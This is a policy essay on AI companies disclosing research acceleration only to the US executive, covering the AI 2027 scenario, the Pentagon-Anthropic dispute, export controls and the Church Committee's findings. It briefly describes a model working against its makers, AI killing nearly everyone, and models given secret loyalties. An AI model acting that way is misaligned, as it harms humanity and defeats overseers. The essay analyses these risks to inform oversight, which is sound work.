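### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes in detail what might happen when a company tells the executive first. It is fiction, but it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It does not recommend the choices it depicts.

A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model in January 2027 that triples the pace of its algorithmic research. The only people who know what the model can do are company insiders, a few dozen American officials and Chinese spies. In February the company briefs the National Security Council and the Defense Department, because the executive is almost the only body that can still stop the company and might find out anyway. The British government learns nothing, since its agreement with OpenBrain covers only models intended for outside use. In July,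 rival companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports OpenBrain by then.

The public learns of a much more powerful successor in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the new model may be working against its makers. By then, algorithmic research is running at about 50 times its unaided speed. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House, which also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

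*AI 2027* then has two endings, depending on one committee vote. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down. The president merges the leading American AI projects, and the committee comes to consist of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Some members fantasise about taking over the world.

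The committee restrains its members. The whole committee must approve any change to the rules that govern the AI. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly ask the models for help in plotting against the others. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle otherwise.

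But the committee includes few supporters of the opposition candidate and reports to nobody in Congress. When the candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this. The election stays fair because enough committee members choose to keep it fair. AI 2027's own summary of this ending says that the AI gives company and government leaders "power over the fate of humanity".

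The scenario illustrates how a company and an executive can check each other and still leave everyone else out, though it doesn't prove what real officials would do. It also suggests that shared logs and joint approval are worth having inside any small group that controls powerful AI. These measures protect the members from each other, but outsiders need a representative who can read the logs.

### Three objections

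Knowing a company's speed-up figure does not let anyone run or control its models. This is the most serious weakness in the claim that executive-only disclosure concentrates power. An agency that receives only this figure once a year gains little more than time to prepare. Even an agency with access to a model may have only limited use of one that runs on the company's own computers, where the company can log requests and refuse some of them.

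Officials who know that a better model exists can still gain control over it by asking to test it, then to use it, and then to use it without restrictions. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 already pushes security agencies to adopt the most advanced models, though not necessarily undisclosed ones. To judge how far a real case had gone, an investigator would need to know whether officials could use models that legislators had never heard of, whether anyone had removed the safeguards, and who could read the logs. Computing power also matters, because an agency that can run a million copies of a model has far more capability than one that can run ten copies of the same one.

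Another objection is that rival companies would prevent any one of them from gaining a decisive lead. Davidson thought even two independent companies would provide much of the protection. Each could check the other's models for secret loyalties. The military could also buy from both, so that one company's AI controls a robot and the other's can shut it down. Staff who change employers also spread what they know, making a large lead harder to keep.

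Competition protects people only while rivals stay close. If the leader moves at four times the old pace and its nearest rival at twice the old pace, the gap between them grows by two months of old-pace progress every month, or ten months of progress after five months. Rivals may also fail to restrain the executive, because several companies can report to the same agency. In the encryption episode, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told the NSA about their progress. An agency in that position could know more about the state of AI than any single company, and competition between the companies would not inform Congress.

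The last objection is that the executive is not a single actor. The NSA, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the Pentagon have different duties and often disagree, and their staff include lawyers and career officials who might refuse an improper order. Davidson himself thought a president would struggle to get American soldiers to help with a coup, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. For now, this is a good reason to think an extreme abuse of power would fail.

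Sharing the secret with several agencies is less reassuring about smaller abuses, because the agencies answer to the same president, who can settle their disputes and limit who is told. Secrecy also makes it hard for dissenters to find each other. Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain how a minority of an army can carry out a coup. The plotters convince everyone that the rest of the army already supports them, so even soldiers who object go along. Officials who know of a secret acceleration could face a milder version of this. If they cannot discuss it outside their small group, each may wrongly assume that everyone else approves. And if AI takes over much of the agencies' work, there will be fewer officials to disagree.

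### Remedies

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules for the use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and more people with the power to object. Their rules would prohibit AI systems from breaking the law, helping anyone insert secret loyalties, or serving a party's interests when the government uses them. To enforce the rules, companies would log how staff and officials use the models, have outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and require several people to approve risky work. Companies would also need security that even their own chief executives could not bypass.

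Access would depend on the capability. Companies would give the public access to AI for general strategy where possible, since it is most dangerous when only one side has it. Where public access was unsafe, trusted people in both branches and several parties would get the same access as the head of state. Hacking tools would go first to defenders of important systems, and several parties would monitor their use. Military capabilities would stay restricted, but more than one government body would oversee them.

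For AI acceleration, the most relevant proposal is that companies share what their internal models can do and how they use their computing power. Auditors would check that this information is accurate and that any redactions are justified. Under this proposal, someone other than Anthropic would have judged whether the redactions in METR's assessment were necessary.

A leader set on seizing power could try to remove these safeguards. Forethought answers that many abuses are opportunistic. A president or chief executive who would never plan a coup might still misuse exclusive access if it came without effort, and safeguards that others had reason to defend would make that less likely. This is plausible, but it means the safeguards must exist before the access does. If legislators learn of an acceleration five months late, officials may already be used to working without them.

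Slowing AI development would reduce the problem at its source. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that a new plan by Larsen and others recommends a verified slowdown by the United States and China, partly because it would reduce the concentration of power in companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the team behind *AI 2027*, in which such a deal delays superintelligence until 2040 and leaves time to spread its power widely. If k fell back to 1, a five-month delay would leave legislators only five months behind, as they would expect. But inspectors could verify a slowdown only if companies first disclosed to them how fast their research was moving.

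## What AI companies and the executive branch offer each other

A company that tells the executive branch about its AI acceleration may want something in return, and officials may want more than the information. A security patronage bargain is an exchange in which a company gives the executive branch access or information and receives contracts, protection or favourable treatment. It needs no written agreement, because each side may learn that it benefits from helping the other.

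Most dealings between companies and governments do not involve patronage. If the Pentagon buys a model because it is the best one available, that is ordinary procurement. A benefit becomes patronage when it depends on unrelated cooperation, for example if an agency clears a model for release sooner because its developer has kept quiet about the pace of its research. Such a bargain would give both sides a reason to keep legislators uninformed even after any security reason for secrecy had passed.

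### What each side has to offer

Companies can offer officials early information about their models and early access to them. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company later gave government partners access, and helped to secure critical software at no cost to national security customers. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that when OpenAI's Sam Altman held meetings at the White House in mid-2026, his main topic was what the company's unreleased Astra models could do.

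Companies can also offer restraint, such as delaying a release or pausing research. Altman talked with the White House about building tools to slow AI development if necessary, and he wanted the government to control those tools. A company that helps design them gives up some freedom, but it gets a say in how they work, and they would also apply to its rivals.

Most obviously, the executive branch can offer money. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. ExecutiveGov reports that the House Intelligence Committee has approved a bill that would significantly increase funding for intelligence agencies' access to the most advanced models. Agencies can also give company staff security clearances and warn them about foreign spies. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and the large power supplies they need.

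Trump's programme for exporting American AI gives the companies it selects faster export licence reviews, priority for federal credit, and government advocacy abroad, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). The executive can also protect companies from rivals and regulators. Chinese developers benefit from chips and from distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly asked for tighter controls on both. The administration has tried to override state AI laws.

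There are good reasons for much of this, and none of it requires secrecy. But officials have wide discretion over who benefits, so they can reward companies that help them.

### Proposals for a partnership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expected the leading companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with the government. He thought Congress would probably have to take part, because the project would cost trillions of dollars and need checks and balances.

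Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Congress would establish and fund the program, and would let the executive sign broad multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Secretary would give the industry's orders top priority with suppliers. These terms would be generous to the companies. Congress would decide whether to start the program, but long contracts would give it fewer chances to change its mind.

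*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes a project of this kind because rival countries might see it as a bid for dominance and sabotage it. It favors deterrence, in which each country knows that others could disable a dangerous AI project, along with tighter chip controls and better protection for model weights. Deterrence would depend on intelligence agencies knowing how fast AI projects were moving. The strategy treats each country as a single actor and gives Congress no particular role.

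Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought also opposed a single project, though tentatively, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought merging the companies' efforts could make both the international race and the security of the models either better or worse. Their main worry was that a merger would concentrate power by removing competition. They wrote about the number of projects, not the powers of Congress, but their argument implies that legislators and courts would have to replace the checks that rival companies had provided.

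A much smaller proposal in the U.S. Senate, section 701 of S. 4615, the intelligence authorisation bill for 2027, would set up a three-year pilot in which the NSA shared intelligence with AI companies about foreign spying, theft and sabotage. To prevent favouritism, the bill would bar the NSA from choosing participants in a way that gave one company a competitive advantage, excluding a company for its political views, or using the pilot to set standards for AI development. However, a company would qualify only if it provided services to an intelligence agency or the Pentagon, so one that lost its government contracts could also lose access to this intelligence.

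The bill would also prevent the public from obtaining anything a company shared with the government under the section, and would let the company keep its trade-secret rights. Participants could pass on the intelligence they received only to other eligible companies and intelligence agencies, unless the NSA authorised wider sharing. As written, this would seem to stop a company from showing that intelligence to a senator without the NSA's permission, though the company could still tell the senator how fast its own research was moving.

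The bill would require the NSA to send the congressional intelligence committees one report on the pilot, at least 90 days before the pilot ended. Since the agency would have 180 days to start the pilot, the report might not arrive until about three and a quarter years after the bill became law. It would cover how well the sharing worked, who took part and whether to continue, but it would not have to describe what the companies had told the government.

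The committee that wrote the bill also wants closer ties. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to arrange two-way exchanges with AI developers, and favours faster clearances for leading AI researchers. The bill would also prohibit payments to obtain national security licences or access to classified information. This would address the crudest form of patronage, but might not cover a company that offered officials information or early access instead of money.

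### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat its services as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide them without the restrictions.

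Anthropic refused publicly. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with it. Within about a day, OpenAI had its own deal to provide AI for classified systems. Hegseth made the designation formal in early March. One of the laws he used requires notice to congressional committees, but he sent their letters as he made the decision, too late for them to influence it. The letters also left out an important part of the reasoning, because they did not describe any milder measures he had considered, although the law's test of necessity suggests that they should have.

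Anthropic brought two lawsuits, because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws, and the courts disagreed.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile" statements in the press. Lin noted that the day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". She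 accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic this broadly.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and in April refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the court gave more weight to the military's judgement during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

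In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Katsas wrote the opinion for the majority, which thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

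On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position.

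The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical technology. A commander would not want to find out mid-operation that a contract, or the model itself, blocked the next step. But ending the contract would have dealt with that problem. Hegseth went much further by ordering contractors to drop Anthropic even for civilian work, which showed other AI companies how much business they could lose by refusing.

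The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about who should know how fast Anthropic's research was moving, but what followed is relevant to secret disclosure. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Around the same time, the NSA was reportedly starting to use it. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial system helped reopen communication. Having something the government needed to know about seems to have improved Anthropic's position considerably.

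### Export controls and the delay of GPT-5.6

The improvement did not last. On June 12, ten days after Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also makes competing models, had raised concerns with Bessent about the safety of Anthropic's models. Amazon may well have been right to do so, but when a company can privately take its concerns about another to a cabinet member, outsiders cannot tell a sincere warning from an attempt to hurt a competitor.

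Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly". He thought the decision undermined the administration's own programme for selling American AI abroad, since foreign customers could lose access overnight.

On June 26, the day the government relaxed the controls for selected partners, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers. The company said it did this at the government's request and had told the government who the customers were. Altman called it "bad news". According to a July 8 report, the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

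*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, uses these events to argue that AI companies now need permission before they can sell a product and face a penalty if they go ahead without it, whatever the executive order says. The administration sets standards for the strongest models, influences who can use them early, and decides when the public can have them. The export controls on Anthropic showed every other company what might happen if it declined a request, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary "in name only".

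The law firm Ropes & Gray had predicted something like this when Trump signed the order. It advised clients that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become standards that everyone has to meet, and that companies that stayed out might face informal pressure.

The argument is persuasive for June and July, when two of the leading companies could not fully release their best models until officials were satisfied. It is less persuasive as a description of a permanent system, because the centre relies mainly on two cases, and a company that accepts a request may have thought it sensible. No company is publicly known to have released a model over the government's objection, so nobody knows how officials would respond if one did. VandeHei later reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but his report would be much stronger evidence for the argument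 if he had named them.

The arrangement gives an AI company less protection than a formal licensing system would. A licence applicant usually knows the criteria, has a deadline for a decision and can appeal. An AI company has none of these, and it cannot easily show that officials treated a rival better. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been justified. It wants Congress to pass a law authorising temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts, and perhaps a way for Congress to override them.

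Officials with power over model releases could use it to learn about models that a company keeps for its own research, even though the power does not directly cover those models. Before clearing a company's next product, they could ask how fast its research was moving, and a company that needed the revenue would find it hard to refuse. A company could also volunteer this information in the hope of faster approval. There is no report that either has happened.

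### Choosing the trusted partners

The executive order also gives the government a say in which "trusted partners" get a new model early. Banks, power companies and hospitals are natural candidates, because they can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals can use it. Ropes & Gray pointed out that early access could also have commercial effects, since some companies would get the most capable models before their competitors.

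The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration deciding, shortly before an election, that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not. The Republicans could then use a better model for weeks without voters or the Democrats knowing. The center also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving the model of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested.

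Nobody has reported anything like this, and the order's stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. But an official could cite security as a respectable excuse. Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2016, so a party committee does have a claim to early help with its security. A model good at finding software flaws is usually good at other things too, so a party given access to protect its email might also use it to analyse voters, test messages and prepare replies to its opponent's advertisements.

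The advantage would be small if the new model were only slightly better than public ones. AI acceleration makes the example more serious, because a few weeks of early access matter more when models are improving quickly. The excluded party could still buy a good model from another company, unless every leading developer had agreed to a similar list.

The developer would have to go along with the choice, and its staff might object or leak it. Outsiders might not find out, because the government has refused to release the partners' names. The good reasons for hiding a hospital's name from hackers do not justify hiding the whole list from legislators. If members of both parties could see the list, an unequal choice between their parties' committees would not stay secret for long.

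### Evidence against a bargain

Anthropic's behaviour is the best evidence that AI companies and the executive branch do not simply trade favours. It rejected terms that would have protected a large contract, and then sued. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their companies stood to gain from its exclusion. If Anthropic later helped with Mythos to gain protection, it got very little, since the export controls followed within two months of the White House meeting.

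Anthropic's refusal does not show that other companies would refuse. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, and told the Pentagon that giving up the two restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values". A company without such commitments might have signed. Anthropic was also objecting to two uses of its models that it considered dangerous. A company would give up much less by keeping quiet about AI acceleration, because it already has commercial reasons for secrecy.

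Officials also gave security reasons for their actions, and some were good. Two appeals judges accepted the Pentagon's. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use, so the demand was not aimed only at Anthropic. The reason for the export controls is harder to judge because the government did not publish it. A security reason does not rule out patronage, because an official can sincerely believe that a model is dangerous and still treat its developer more harshly over an old quarrel.

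Competition between AI companies makes a lasting alliance between the executive and a single company less likely, because rivals will complain about favours and the government can buy from several of them. When Anthropic was in trouble, OpenAI's release was delayed as well. But competition also weakens each company in negotiations. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and he soon had a deal with one of them, OpenAI.

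The executive branch was also divided. While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, other agencies were asking how to use the company's newest model. Axios reported that Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed about how much the Treasury should be involved. A company in a dispute with one department may therefore find support in another, at least until the president takes a side.

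On balance, the record of 2026 suggests that officials rewarded cooperation and punished refusal often enough for companies to notice, and that companies used early information to improve their relations with the government. Nobody has shown that a company received a contract, an approval or any other favour for hiding AI acceleration from Congress.

### How secrecy changes each side's leverage

A company loses some leverage when it reports its acceleration to officials, who may not have known what to ask for and can now demand the models behind it. It still has some because briefings soon go out of date when research is moving quickly, and officials have to stay on good terms with the company to get the next one.

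Officials gain when the terms of their relationship with AI companies are secret. Each company negotiates alone, without knowing what its rivals accepted or received, so it cannot complain that they were treated better. Journalists and legislators who might have taken its side will not hear about the dispute.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how publicity can help a company. Because the dispute was public, former judges, retired officers, civil-liberties groups and trade associations were able to file briefs supporting Anthropic. Courts can examine classified evidence in private, but outside groups cannot comment on a government demand they have not seen.

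A hypothetical example shows how secrecy might change a company's decision. Suppose accepting the government's terms would cost a company $300 million, and refusing would bring a $400 million penalty. If the company has a 50% chance of getting the penalty overturned, refusing costs $200 million on average, so it should refuse. If secrecy makes the penalty harder to challenge and cuts that chance to 10%, refusing costs $360 million on average, so it should accept.

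Secrecy can also give each side leverage over the other. Once officials have known about an acceleration for several months without telling Congress, the company can embarrass them by revealing this. The officials can embarrass the company by revealing safety problems it reported in confidence, and they may be able to prosecute anyone who leaks classified details. Each side then has a reason to protect the other, even if neither wanted a bargain at the start. A congressional committee that already knew about the acceleration would weaken this leverage, because neither side could threaten to tell it. A company under improper pressure could also complain to the committee.

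## How US agencies used secret intelligence powers at home: the Church Committee's findings

The fullest record of American security agencies misusing secret powers at home comes from a Senate committee that investigated them in 1975 and 1976. In one of the programmes it uncovered, private companies secretly gave telegrams to the government for nearly 30 years. This programme is a useful precedent for a secret shared by a technology company and the executive branch, because the committee reconstructed how the companies came to agree, who else knew, and how the programme changed.

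### The committee and its methods

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had been spying on anti-war activists, which its charter did not allow. The Senate's Watergate inquiry had already shown that the White House had directed intelligence agencies to run constitutionally doubtful operations at home. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a select committee of six Democrats and five Republicans. Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, chaired it, and John Tower, a Republican from Texas, was vice chairman.

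The Church Committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents in 16 months, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The senators met mostly in closed session to protect intelligence sources, but held televised hearings on a few cases of misconduct. The Senate had also given the committee the unusual power to publish, by majority vote, information that the executive had classified.

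The Church Committee's staff struggled to find out what to ask the NSA. Snider (1999), one of two young staff members assigned to investigate the agency, describes the problem in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*. Congress's research service could supply only one paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. The two Senate committees that funded the NSA each had one staff member cleared for information about it. Neither staff member had heard of anything worrying, and the complaints from retired NSA employees were about parking spaces.

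The breakthrough came in May 1975 from CIA records. The agency had compiled about 800 pages of its employees' recollections of possible abuses, and two passages mentioned the NSA. One referred to an office in New York for copying telegrams, and the other to a request to monitor anti-war activists.

### The FBI's campaigns and the CIA's files

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was a set of secret FBI operations to disrupt political groups. The FBI began it in 1956, partly because Supreme Court rulings had made it hard to prosecute Communists, and ended it in 1971 under threat of exposure. It first targeted the Communist Party, and later the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, Black nationalists and the New Left, which one FBI supervisor could define only as "more or less an attitude".

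The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counts 2,370 approved actions. FBI agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, contacted employers to get people fired, and encouraged violent groups to fight each other. They also falsely labelled members of such groups as police informers, which could get them killed. When investigators asked an FBI section chief whether luck or planning had prevented any deaths, he answered that "it just happened that way".

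The FBI produced documents showing that several attorneys general, presidential advisers and members of a House appropriations subcommittee had at least some notice of COINTELPRO's operations against Communists and white hate groups. It had not told them about the most dangerous techniques, and there is no record that any of them asked for more detail. The FBI treated their silence as permission to continue. It could not show that it had told anyone outside the bureau about the other three operations.

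Martin Luther King Jr. was one of the main targets. A House committee's account in the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records* traces the FBI's investigation of his organisation to a suspicion in 1962 that two of his associates were Communists. After his "dream" speech in August 1963, the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division called him the country's "most dangerous and effective Negro leader". The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) report that the FBI tapped his home telephone, initially with Attorney General Robert Kennedy's approval, and hid microphones in his hotel rooms 16 times.

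The FBI mailed King a recording from those microphones, with a note that he and his advisers understood as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. It also warned congressional leaders about him "off the record". The FBI thus used secret briefings, which are usually proposed as a means of oversight, to turn legislators against a private citizen.

The CIA began Operation CHAOS in August 1967, after President Johnson asked how much foreign influence there was on domestic dissent. The Rockefeller Commission, a presidential inquiry into the CIA, found that in six years the operation compiled about 13,000 files, 7,200 of them on American citizens. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the CIA indexed some 300,000 people in the operation's computer system.

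The CIA also opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters between 1953 and 1973, including one to Richard Nixon when he was a presidential candidate. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI signed a document telling Nixon, by then president, that mail opening was illegal and had stopped. The document was right about the law, but the CIA was still opening mail. Nixon approved a proposal to resume the practice and changed his mind five days later, but the CIA continued anyway. Telling an executive agency about something therefore does not guarantee that the president will know.

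### SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the military access to all international telegrams. In August 1945, with the war ending, the Army sent two men to New York to ask the three main telegraph companies to let it keep copying foreign governments' messages. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* recounts their work almost day by day.

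An ITT official "very definitely and finally" refused the Army's request. Western Union agreed, unless the Attorney General ruled that the copying was illegal. The Army men then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that failed to cooperate. ITT's president agreed that day, on condition that the Attorney General found the programme lawful. RCA's president also wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

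The Communications Act of 1934 prohibited telegraph staff from divulging messages, and the companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The executives also feared that the communications union would find out and expose them.

By October 9, 1945, all three companies were taking part in a programme codenamed SHAMROCK. Nobody has found a record of the Attorney General's approval. The committee inferred at one point that he must have given it, because the programme went ahead, but conceded in its detailed account that no document shows this. Snider, who read the Army's file, wrote that the programme began without his approval. In March 1946 an Army officer noted that the arrangement's legality was still unsettled and that only two or three people in each company knew about it.

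By 1947 the companies wanted assurances from President Truman as well. That December, Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he was speaking for Truman, told ITT and RCA that their help was essential and that they would not face federal prosecution. He warned that he could not bind his successors. The next Defense Secretary, Louis Johnson, renewed the assurances in 1949. The committee found no evidence that the companies ever asked again.

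Congress had one chance to decide whether the programme should continue. In June 1948, Forrestal's office sought an amendment that would have let agencies chosen by the president obtain foreign governments' messages. Officials confidentially told the chairmen of the Senate and House Judiciary Committees about the government's position with the companies. The Senate committee approved the amendment in a closed meeting, though not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the Defense Department did not want "an airing of the whole matter" so late in the legislative session. The amendment apparently went no further.

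A Defense Department official still thought the effort had given the administration "sufficient ammunition" to keep the arrangement going. Officials came away more confident, even though Congress had not made the programme lawful and most members had never heard of it. Critics of narrow briefings fear that they give officials this kind of political cover.

SHAMROCK ran for another 27 years. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman knew of it. One mid-ranking manager oversaw it from 1952 to 1970, and Tordella told Snider that he sometimes heard nothing about it for years. In 1966 the CIA rented an office in Manhattan for the NSA, disguised as a television tape company, where the NSA could copy the telegrams.

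Meanwhile, the programme had become much more powerful. In the 1950s the NSA received miles of punched paper tape, and several witnesses said the volume was too great for staff to select messages by content. In the early 1960s RCA switched to magnetic tape. By 1964 the NSA could sort RCA's telegrams by computer and pick out those of particular Americans. ITT switched soon afterwards. In SHAMROCK's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

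The companies apparently did not know about this change. They assumed the NSA wanted only foreign messages, and the NSA staff who dealt with them said the companies never asked what it was extracting. ITT and RCA employees in Washington thought they were giving telegrams to the FBI. In 1968 a vice president at Western Union International discovered a microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. The government courier who collected the film said he did not know why the arrangement existed or what anyone did with the messages.

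The companies and the NSA both said that no company received money or favours for cooperating. If they were right, SHAMROCK was not a security patronage bargain. An appeal to patriotism, a promise of protection from prosecution and, for ITT, the fear of being the only holdout were enough to persuade the companies to take part.

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on May 15, 1975. The NSA later explained that the program was no longer a valuable source of foreign intelligence and that the risk of exposure had grown.

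### How SHAMROCK became public

The NSA at first offered to tell only Church and Tower about SHAMROCK, but Snider could not get the two senators together for a briefing. In August 1975 the New York Times reported that the agency had been eavesdropping on Americans' international communications. The NSA briefed Snider only after that report, because it wanted to explain its side of the story.

The Ford administration refused to let anyone testify publicly about the programme. President Ford telephoned members of the committee, and Attorney General Edward Levi came in person to argue that publication would harm national security. The senators voted to publish anyway, and Snider remembered the vote as largely along party lines. On November 6, Church read the report aloud, including the companies' names. Snider wrote in 1999 that he knew of no other congressional committee that had voted to publish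 information over a president's claim that it was classified.

The committee was still missing some records. In March 1976 the Defense Department told it that the NSA had "discovered" a file on SHAMROCK, and in April nine more documents turned up in the National Archives. The accounts of the 1945 meetings and the failed amendment come from these records. Snider thought it highly suspicious that the records appeared months after his investigation had closed.

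### From foreign threats to domestic critics

The NSA picked out Americans' messages using watch lists of names that other agencies supplied. In the early 1960s these agencies were mainly interested in travel to Cuba and threats to the president. In October 1967 the Army asked whether foreign governments were influencing the peace movement and "Black Power" organisations. A senior NSA official called the request unprecedented.

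Between 1967 and 1973, about 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance list, and the FBI supplied roughly 950 of them. The list included celebrities, members of radical groups and ordinary protesters. The lists produced about 2,000 reports, but the Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for, or control of, the dissidents.

The NSA hid this work more carefully because it was sensitive. In 1969 it wrote a charter for the watch-list programme, codenamed MINARET, removed its own name from the reports, stopped filing them with its other intelligence, and classified them all as top secret. Most of the intercepted messages were personal and innocuous. The committee concluded that the NSA was so secretive about them because they involved American citizens.

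MINARET ended in 1973 partly because of a criminal case. The Justice Department learned of the watch lists when it asked intelligence agencies whether they had conducted any electronic surveillance connected with the prosecution. Attorney General Elliot Richardson then told the NSA that the legality of the lists was doubtful. The agency's new director, General Lew Allen, had already suspended the watch-list reports.

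The White House's political use of domestic intelligence was older than the Vietnam War, and neither party had a monopoly on it. The Church Committee gives examples from six administrations:

- **Franklin Roosevelt** asked the FBI to file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy.
- **Harry Truman** received inside information on labour unions' negotiating plans and on what journalists intended to publish.
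- **Dwight Eisenhower** received reports on Eleanor Roosevelt's social and political contacts with foreign officials.
- **John Kennedy's** administration had the FBI wiretap a congressional staff member and a Washington law firm.
- **Lyndon Johnson** asked the FBI to check its files on the staff of his 1964 opponent, Barry Goldwater.
- **Richard Nixon** authorised wiretaps that produced purely political information, some of it about a Supreme Court justice.

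Tom Charles Huston, a Nixon aide who drew up a plan for more illegal surveillance in 1970, told the committee how targets could multiply. Officials might start with "the kid with a bomb", move on to a kid with a picket sign, and end with someone who had the opposing candidate's bumper sticker. Some investigations continued for years despite finding nothing. The FBI spent more than 25 years looking for Communist connections in the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, even though an agent reported in the first year that the organisation tended to avoid Communists.

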